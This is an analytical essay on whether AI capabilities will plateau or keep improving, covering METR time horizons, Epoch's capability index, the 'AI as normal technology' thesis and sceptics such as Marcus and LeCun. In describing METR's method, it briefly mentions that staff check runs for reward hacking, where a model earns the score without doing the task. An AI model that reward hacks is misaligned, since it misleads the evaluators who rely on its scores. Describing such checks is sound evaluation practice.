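# Will AI capabilities level off or keep improving? The case for measured expectations over the next decade

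## What is being forecast, and how AI progress is measured

AI forecasters try to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a future date, and how much they will have changed ordinary work by then. Most of the current debate is about frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them by training very large neural networks on text, code and other data. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph. By late 2026 the leading models could finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person days. Forecasters disagree about whether the improvement will stop, continue at its present pace or speed up between now and the mid-2030s. They also disagree about when it will affect the output of firms and countries noticeably.

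Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because people use "AI progress" to mean three different things. The first is capability, or whether next year's best systems will do tasks that this year's cannot. The second is diffusion, the spread of AI into the routine work of firms and people. The third is expectations, or whether what the public, investors and governments believe about AI matches the systems or their use.

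AI capability and its practical use can advance at different rates. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a future in which the best systems stop improving while firms keep finding uses for existing ones. Capability can also grow faster than usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the field. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them rank highest on Epoch's capability index.

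A chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done a lot to set expectations about AI. It plots the increasingly long tasks that AI models can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting the chart, often suggesting that models will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, but the chart measures something much narrower.

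### Stalling, slowing, continuing, accelerating

Hobbs and colleagues group possible futures up to 2030 into four classes. In "Progress Stalls", existing methods run into fundamental limits after 2025, and researchers find no innovation on the scale of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models). The best systems stay roughly as capable as they are now. They quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up and need detailed prompting and review. In "Progress Slows", researchers have already made the easy gains, and further progress is incremental. Systems in 2030 handle well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days, while people define the tasks and check the important decisions.

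In "Progress Continues", rapid gains persist. Systems do many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month, and people mostly set the general direction and limits. The systems remain poor at learning as they go and at coping with complicated real-world settings. In "Progress Accelerates", systems eventually match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, and can pursue broad strategic goals and revise them when circumstances change. Robots still largely lag behind humans, except those built for a specific job.

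The OECD paper assigns no probabilities to the classes. It says the evidence cannot rule any of them out, and the experts consulted for it had little confidence in their ability to predict. Its evidence stops at October 2025, which matters most for the stall, because later measurements show the best systems still improving through 2026. If progress does stall, it will do so later and at a higher level than the paper describes.

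These classes describe where systems stand in 2030. Restating them as rates makes it easier to follow events year by year. A plateau is a period of years in which the best systems do not improve. Progress is slowing when each year adds less than the year before but still adds something, steady when each year adds about the same, and accelerating when each year adds more.

Whether AI progress looks steady or accelerating depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose the longest task a model can manage goes from one hour to two in the first year and from two hours to four in the next. The second year's gain is twice the first's in hours, but each year is one doubling. Forecasters mostly count in doublings, so "steady progress" in this field usually means exponential growth, which a newcomer could easily take for acceleration.

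### Why tests wear out

The obvious way to measure capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a score. But benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models soon score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone then writes a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones, so the trend line breaks. Results on one test also don't help much in predicting results on the next. Someone reading speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the scores of 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension scores would start rising quickly after 2016.

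Saturation also produces a false plateau. No score can pass 100%, so scores level off as models approach that limit, even if the models are still improving. Replacement tests have the opposite fault, because their designers pick problems that current models fail, so every model starts near the bottom. Forecasts for 2030 face a worse problem, because most of the tests that could challenge the models of 2030 do not exist yet.

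### METR's time horizon

METR grades every task by how long it takes a person. Two-second tasks and eight-hour tasks can then be compared on the same scale, and so can the models that can do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, calls it the 50% time horizon.

The work begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set combined 66 tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds each with two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. Experts get about eight hours to make progress on a RE-Bench problem. Each task is self-contained, has clear instructions and can be scored automatically.

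METR then times professionals doing the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of results, it hires people with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to be quick. A blogger's review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* adds that METR paid them for speed or success and cut attempts off at eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on a logarithmic scale, so that one very slow person does not dominate the result. Where reliable times are missing, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

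These people start each task without already knowing the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and thinks its times are probably longer than an expert who already knew the project would need.

Next comes the model. METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it, and runs it six times on each task. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the job. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the fit uses the logarithm of human time, so the curve amounts to

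p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, b is the steepness of the curve and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. Take an invented model with h at 60 minutes and b at 1. It would succeed at half of one-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and four fifths of 15-minute tasks, which is why an 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

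METR's estimates have changed as its tasks have changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the table shows the new values beside earlier ones. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
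| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | none | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | none | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half between the two columns, though the model was the same. METR notes that the new values generally fall inside the old confidence intervals, but that mostly reflects how wide those intervals were. The original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not believe the top of that range but had too few long tasks to exclude it.

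A small number of tasks can change the estimated time horizon considerably. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. That would suggest a 50% horizon above an hour, but the model failed every task lasting two to four hours. Those failures lowered the fitted curve, and the estimate came out at 59 minutes.

The warning about 16 hours has the same cause. To estimate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Once a model completes nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports, for example, that correcting a mistake in the fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up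 to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The January values for suite 1.1 in the table predate that correction. According to the same post, the uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, an outside experiment on the model OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how badly a lack of long tasks can distort an estimate. It concerns a different measure, the length of problem a model can solve without writing out any reasoning, but the fitting is similar. Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the straightforward fit gave a horizon of 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks, to stand in for the missing ones, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

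The measure that was supposed to outlast saturation has also had trouble with it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated" early in the year. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, presents a new round of measurements that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about one work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come from a different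 set of tasks, for which METR partly estimated the human times, so comparing the 16 hours reported in May with the work week reported in November would not give a reliable growth rate.

The models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by the models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review.

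### How fast is the horizon growing?

The measured doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. The 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. On the January 2026 suite, METR got 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old suite, because the revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones. For models released since 2024, it got 89 days. Later estimates cluster around four months, including the UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 estimate of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon.

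Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of a little over three if it doubles every seven months, eight if it doubles every four months, and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

The meaning of "continuing" also depends on the doubling time. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours in early 2026, between five and six doublings short of a working month, which is roughly 167 hours. If each doubling takes seven months, models would reach the OECD's month-long tasks in the spring of 2029, early enough to fit its "Progress Continues" class. If each takes four months, they would get there around the end of 2027. A forecaster who expects the recent pace to hold is therefore predicting faster progress than that class requires, at least on tasks like METR's. These dates assume exponential growth, which is itself disputed.

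The restriction to METR's kind of task is serious. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends but time horizons of very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single number of hours can describe AI capabilities in general.

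### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's answer to saturation is to stitch many benchmarks together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score, using a method from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. The method assumes that each model has a capability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

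A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates the capability of every model together with the difficulty and slope of every benchmark (the slope is how steeply scores rise with capability), choosing the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected.

The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra may share almost no benchmarks that are informative about both, but models released between them share benchmarks with each, so the fit can compare the two indirectly. A saturated benchmark still helps place older models. Epoch set the scale's zero and the size of a point arbitrarily, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

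On this scale, Epoch puts GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. Hong names Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the current top models, so the record should be 167 or higher. The index rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch's trend line for the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By this measure, progress in 2026 was steady and clearly faster than in 2023.

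The two measures roughly agree. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is close to the doubling times measured directly. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from the same models that METR measured.

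Both measures also tend to test the same kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models on them. Epoch acknowledges that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without checkable answers.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that every chart of this kind has a more basic problem, which is that AI capability has no interval scale. On an interval scale, each one-unit step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Benchmarks can usually rank two models, but they cannot establish how much better one is, and claims that AI is "accelerating" or "hitting the wall" require that. The ECI's steps are equal by assumption, in that one more point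 of C always adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on a given benchmark, but equal gains in log-odds are not necessarily equally useful.

Lewis seems right about this, and it should make people slower to announce small changes of pace. It matters less for judging whether progress has plateaued. If new models stopped outranking old ones on fresh tests for several years, the rankings alone would show a plateau.

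### Expectations can be wrong in either direction

In November 2026, people were revising their expectations of AI both up and down. Naam argued that benchmark charts greatly overstate what models achieve in real research work at OpenAI and Google, and that people should therefore expect less. That month Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter published *Quickly, There's No Time*, about forecasters who had moved their predicted dates for very powerful AI earlier after METR reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but complained that they should have made it months before.

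Test results have also surprised people on both sides. In 2025 the leaders of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. By Naam's account, the scenario had models completing software tasks that take people months by now, and the reported figure is about a week. People who held that view have had to lower their expectations, while those who thought in October 2025 that AI systems were already about as good as they would get have had to raise theirs.

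## The case for measured expectations: real gains, slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think AI could transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but that this will take decades. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the view of AI as something like a new species that could outthink people and escape their control. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and admits to wanting the same.

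### The chain from method to effect

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into steps: researchers invent methods, such as large language models; companies build products on them; people start using the products; and eventually firms reorganise their work around the new tools. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, treats the last step as a separate stage called adaptation. He thinks it takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering, where AI use has spread unusually quickly.

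Each step is slow for a different reason. Turning methods into products is slow mostly because learning from mistakes is hard in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more conditions and so collect more data, but this has taken over two decades because safety limits how quickly developers can expand each round of driving. The problem is milder in office work, but much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads, so developers may have to repeat this learning in every sector, and sometimes in every firm.

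The main obstacle to using AI products in high-stakes work is that their failures are hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and child protection. Most still used simple statistical techniques that are decades old. To show how a more complex tool can fail, they cite a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software. It seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having identified the condition themselves.

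The evidence that the last step is slow comes from the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains took about 40 years, and came when owners rebuilt factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

The evidence for these delays is uneven. The sepsis case explains why a hospital would be careful, but it is much less relevant to an accountant who can open a chatbot and check the result. For ordinary office work, the argument depends mainly on how close the analogy between AI and electricity is.

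### Why more capability might not bring much more power

Narayanan and Kapoor also question how much power a very capable AI system would have, defining power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, despite being almost the same biologically, because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. On this view AI is another tool, so AI working alone should be compared with people who also have AI.

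They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed of calculation decides the game, but they think few real tasks are like that. They argue that in many other tasks, much of the remaining error is due to chance, and trained people already perform close to the limit. Narayanan's clearest example in 2026 was the weather, which no intelligence could forecast precisely a year ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic.

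The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, supports the same view with the example of the Manhattan Project. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. The project needed brilliant scientists, but they were far from enough. But the example also helps the opposing case. The whole project, including the plants, took about three years because a government at war was willing to pay to get past every bottleneck at once.

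### Why this is not a prediction of a plateau

None of this requires AI to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to "increase indefinitely". They suggest some reasons why methods might advance more slowly than the number of papers implies, such as researchers concentrating on one popular design, but they write that their economic argument would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast.

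Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange and told readers who had been persuaded by the disappointment that they might not have understood the thesis. A forecaster who adopts the normal-technology view because one model disappoints will presumably drop it when the next one impresses, though neither release is much evidence of how long firms take to reorganise.

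Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning to claim that "AGI is not a milestone", the title of their May 2025 essay. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means either AI that thinks roughly as people do or AI that can do most economically valuable work. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, summarizes the claim as meaning that no capability threshold leads to sudden impacts. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan went further and agreed that AGI is, in one sense, already here. Today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving further, as people deal with unreliability and regulation and connect the models to existing systems.

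In his keynote, he also responds to those who expect AI to accelerate by improving itself. He takes the possibility seriously, and says his framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. But he thinks people are lumping together four things that don't imply one another: AI that builds its successor, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Even the first is vague. It could mean a model that tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps those that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (an automated search for the best settings), or it could mean replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expects the near-term version to improve things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and to help much less with creativity, which nobody knows how to score.

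The "unless and until" could make his argument impossible to disprove. Narayanan mostly avoids this by also claiming that no achievement inside an AI company's laboratory, including self-improvement, will suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim could turn out to be false. His talk does not address METR's November measurements, which were published four months later, but longer time horizons alone would not contradict him.

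### The cost of reliability

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, reaches a similar timescale from engineering experience. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put AGI about a decade away, partly because of the work needed to make systems reliable. Engineers describe reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Karpathy says each further nine takes about as much work as the one before, so an impressive demonstration may come near the start of the job.

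Reliability per step matters because errors compound. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step must succeed, and failures are independent. With 90% reliability per step, the whole task succeeds about 12% of the time. With 99%, that rises to 82%, and with 99.9%, to 98%. Systems that detect and correct their mistakes do better than this.

Under Karpathy's rule, each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work and cuts the error rate tenfold. An industry that doubles its effort every year or so would therefore take less time to reach each new nine than the one before. The rule is a reason to expect a long wait only if effort stops growing so quickly, or if the jobs that matter need a great many nines.

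Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years, using 10 to 12 measures of reliability. These covered whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools) gives consistent results, handles small changes, detects when it has failed, and fails in ways people can recover from. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

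Accuracy can mislead a buyer because it doesn't measure consistency. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm could assign it those and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks were partly consistent and partly mixed, which suggests that real models fall somewhere between the two. Equal gains in percentage points can also differ in practical value. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy hardly changes how a firm can use an agent, while going from 89% to 99% cuts the failure rate from 11% to 1%.

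### Looking at markets instead of tests

Others reach measured expectations by relying on different evidence. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, wrote in November 2026 that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect utopia or catastrophe listen to people in the industry. He was answering a critic who had extrapolated from METR's horizon and Epoch's index to predict very short timelines. Naam, whose article Hanania cites, wants forecasters to become "AI empiricists" and use records of what models accomplish inside companies.

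The advice is sensible, but market indicators don't all agree. Employment and economic growth look ordinary so far, but investment does not. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend about $760 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to The Korea Times. Many of the people risking that money evidently expect something larger than an ordinary software cycle. They may be wrong, as investors in new technologies often have been, but anyone who trusts markets has to explain why the labour market deserves more weight than investment. On the normal-technology view, employment and output also respond slowly to AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor would predict little change in 2026, but so would someone who expects upheaval in 2029.

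### What would have to happen by 2030

*AI as Normal Technology* gives no probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and offer some predictions by which to judge it. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control, and slow uptake to remain the norm wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. For persuasion, they do not count tests in which an AI talks people into giving to charity, since people often do that anyway.

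Their boldest prediction, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), is that demand for software engineers will hold up and may even grow, because cheaper software leads people to want far more of it. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists in which AI slowed growth in the number of software engineers by about 3 percentage points a year, but the number still rose.

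*The pause before the gale* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that a New York Times panel of experts expected no mass unemployment over the next five years, and expected productivity to rise mainly in the minority of firms willing to rethink how they work. The article also cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that AI investment, including its productivity benefits, would add 0.41 to 0.43 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2026 and 2027. The bank expected AI capabilities to keep improving rapidly, faster than firms could make use of them. According to the article, productivity gains like those of the 1990s would come after this transition.

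The table turns these expectations into testable predictions for 2027 to 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor made the first four, though without these deadlines or thresholds.

| Expectation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People specify and check most work that AI does | Firms routinely leave high-stakes work to general-purpose agents with nobody supervising |
| Slow uptake where errors are costly | Hospitals or courts hand important decisions to new models within a year or two of release |
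| Steady or growing demand for software engineers | Employment of engineers falls sharply while the amount of software keeps rising |
| No clear AI advantage in forecasting elections | AI repeatedly beats trained teams of people who have simple tools |
| Output growth within the historical range | Several years of productivity growth well above the 1990s boom |

Ordinary economic growth in 2030 would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's position only if models had also kept improving rapidly, because a plateau in capability would produce ordinary growth too. If the time horizon is about a work week now and keeps doubling every four months, it will reach roughly ten years of human work by late 2029. If growth barely changed despite that progress, it would be very strong evidence for their position.

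### What if AI does the work of adopting AI?

The delays in their chain come largely from work that someone has to do, which includes connecting a model to the firm's databases, writing down what experienced employees know, redesigning procedures and preparing documents for the regulator. Most of this work happens at a computer, and AI is getting better at computer work. A sufficiently capable AI system might help redesign the office that uses it, which electric motors could not do for the factories they powered. In that case, the 40 years that electricity took would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

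The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* makes part of this argument, noting that AI can reach millions of users at once over existing networks, without physical installation, and that AI can help develop better AI, which earlier technologies could not do for themselves. Competition could shorten the delays further, because a new firm that starts out with AI has no old procedures to reorganise and can take customers from firms that do. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a variant in which investors buy dental practices or accounting firms and rebuild them around AI, but they think it is too early to say whether that is more than hype.

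Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reply that software engineering has already tested the idea. Programmers have the most capable agents, face few regulations and can build whatever tools they need to adopt AI. Yet in a study they cite of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

They explain the gap by dividing the work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has compressed the middle part. If that part was a fraction f of the total work, and AI makes it instant while the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

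1 / (1 − f)

Narayanan puts execution at perhaps a third of the work, which caps the overall speed-up at 1.5 times even if AI made execution instant. Studies have found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, which would give caps of 1.1 and 2.6 times. Making AI better at coding cannot raise the cap unless AI also takes over more of the job, and a tenfold speed-up would need it to take over 90%.

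The objection is that f will grow. AI systems can already do some testing and planning, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people will be able to delegate more decisions over time. They answer that once every competitor can delegate a decision, that decision no longer gives any of them an advantage, and human effort moves to harder ones. That explains why engineers might stay busy, but it doesn't show that adoption stays slow, since a firm could make harder decisions and still change very quickly.

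Accountability is a better reason to expect delay. Someone has to answer for software that loses a customer's money, and Narayanan and Kapoor think today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship important code they don't understand. If reliability improves, they want norms, liability law and regulation to keep people responsible anyway, so part of their forecast depends on policies they hope for. Societies can require human control, as existing law already does in many sectors, but rivals that supervise less may be faster and cheaper, which would create pressure to drop the requirement.

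Some delays would remain even with perfect AI and willing regulators. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. AI might choose better drugs to test and process the paperwork overnight, but it can't shorten the wait when a trial must follow patients for five years. The objection is therefore strongest where delays come from office work. In fields such as software, marketing and accounting, AI could plausibly cut those delays from decades to years. The objection is much weaker in medicine, construction and other fields that depend on biological processes, physical building or legislation.

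The argument from slow adoption also leaves out people who use AI to cause harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. For harmful uses, they rest their case on society's ability to strengthen its defences. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. Thompson accepts their account of slow effects on jobs but thinks the dangers could arrive much sooner.

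## The case that capabilities will level off

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving while its effects arrive slowly. Other sceptics think capabilities themselves will level off, because they believe today's models lack something that more data and computing power can't supply. They disagree about what that is.

### What today's models may lack

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks neural networks can't generalise reliably. Developers train a network by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the training examples. Marcus argues that the network then does well on cases that resemble those examples but is unpredictable on others, because it hasn't learned the underlying rule. A child who understands addition can add numbers of any length, but a network trained on short sums may fail on long ones.

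In a June 2025 essay, Marcus described the weakness as a failure to build world models, by which he means explicit records of what exists and what is true, updated as things change. A conventional chess program keeps such a record of the board, but a language model can recite the rules of chess and then propose an illegal move. He blames the same gap for hallucinations, the invented facts that models present as true. He wants developers to combine neural networks with older symbolic software, which works with explicit rules and variables.

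That month he also drew on *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple experiment on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of discs between pegs and n discs need at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small stacks but failed almost completely on larger ones, even when given the procedure. Critics replied that the largest stacks needed more moves than a model could write out, and that another puzzle had no solution at some of the sizes tested. Output limits can't explain all the Tower of Hanoi failures, since models were already failing at around ten discs, or 1,023 moves. But models could often write a short program that solved the puzzle, so the experiment is better evidence that they carry out long procedures poorly than that they don't understand the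 solution.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, led AI research at Meta before leaving to start his own company. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Part of his argument is about data. In a March 2025 talk he put the text used to train a large model at roughly 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has received

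16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

By this estimate, a small child has already seen as much data as the model has read. The child's data also covers objects, space, and cause and effect, much of which people never write down.

LeCun also objects that language models produce answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so errors compound as they do in a task with many steps. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of staying correct, and a 10,000-token answer has almost none. The weakness of this argument is its assumption that errors are irretrievable, since reasoning models often go back and correct them.

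LeCun would rather build systems that predict the consequences of actions and search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move in a video, so his networks learn a compressed description of a scene and predict that instead of every pixel. Meta trained one of them, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories it had not seen. The result is promising for robotics, but it is far from showing that the approach will overtake language models. LeCun's claim is also compatible with years of further progress, since language models could keep getting better at code and mathematics without ever reaching what he means by human-level intelligence.

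In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focused on a different limitation: models don't learn on the job. Developers stop changing a model's weights before they release it, and anything a user teaches it afterwards exists only in its context, the text it reads before replying. Next Futures' *Tech Trends 2026 update*, from the consultancy Deloitte, notes that models often lose important details in long conversations. Patel compares correcting a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away and writing instructions for the next one. Human employees become useful over months because corrections accumulate. Developers could keep training a model on each firm's work, but new training tends to damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They can also give a model notes, but these help it remember facts more than learn skills.

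Patel gave this as a reason to expect a delay, and guessed that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by about 2032. Others expect a slowdown for reasons outside the models' design. Ge and colleagues fit an S-curve to METR's data, and the philosopher Toby Ord stresses the rising cost of further gains.

### Three announced walls

In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. At the time, many researchers relied on scaling laws, the observed pattern that larger networks trained on more data get predictably better at predicting text. Marcus warned that the pattern might not last, and that predicting text well is different from understanding it. He pointed to research in which larger models had improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

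OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and GPT-4 within a year. GPT-4 was far better at reasoning and common sense than the models Marcus had written about. It was also more truthful, but it still made things up, and so do the models of 2026. Marcus has defended the essay by saying that the wall he meant was reliability. He was right that scale alone would not fix hallucinations, but the title was badly wrong as a forecast for AI in general.

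The next announcement of a plateau was better supported. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Marcus took the reports as confirmation that progress was levelling off.

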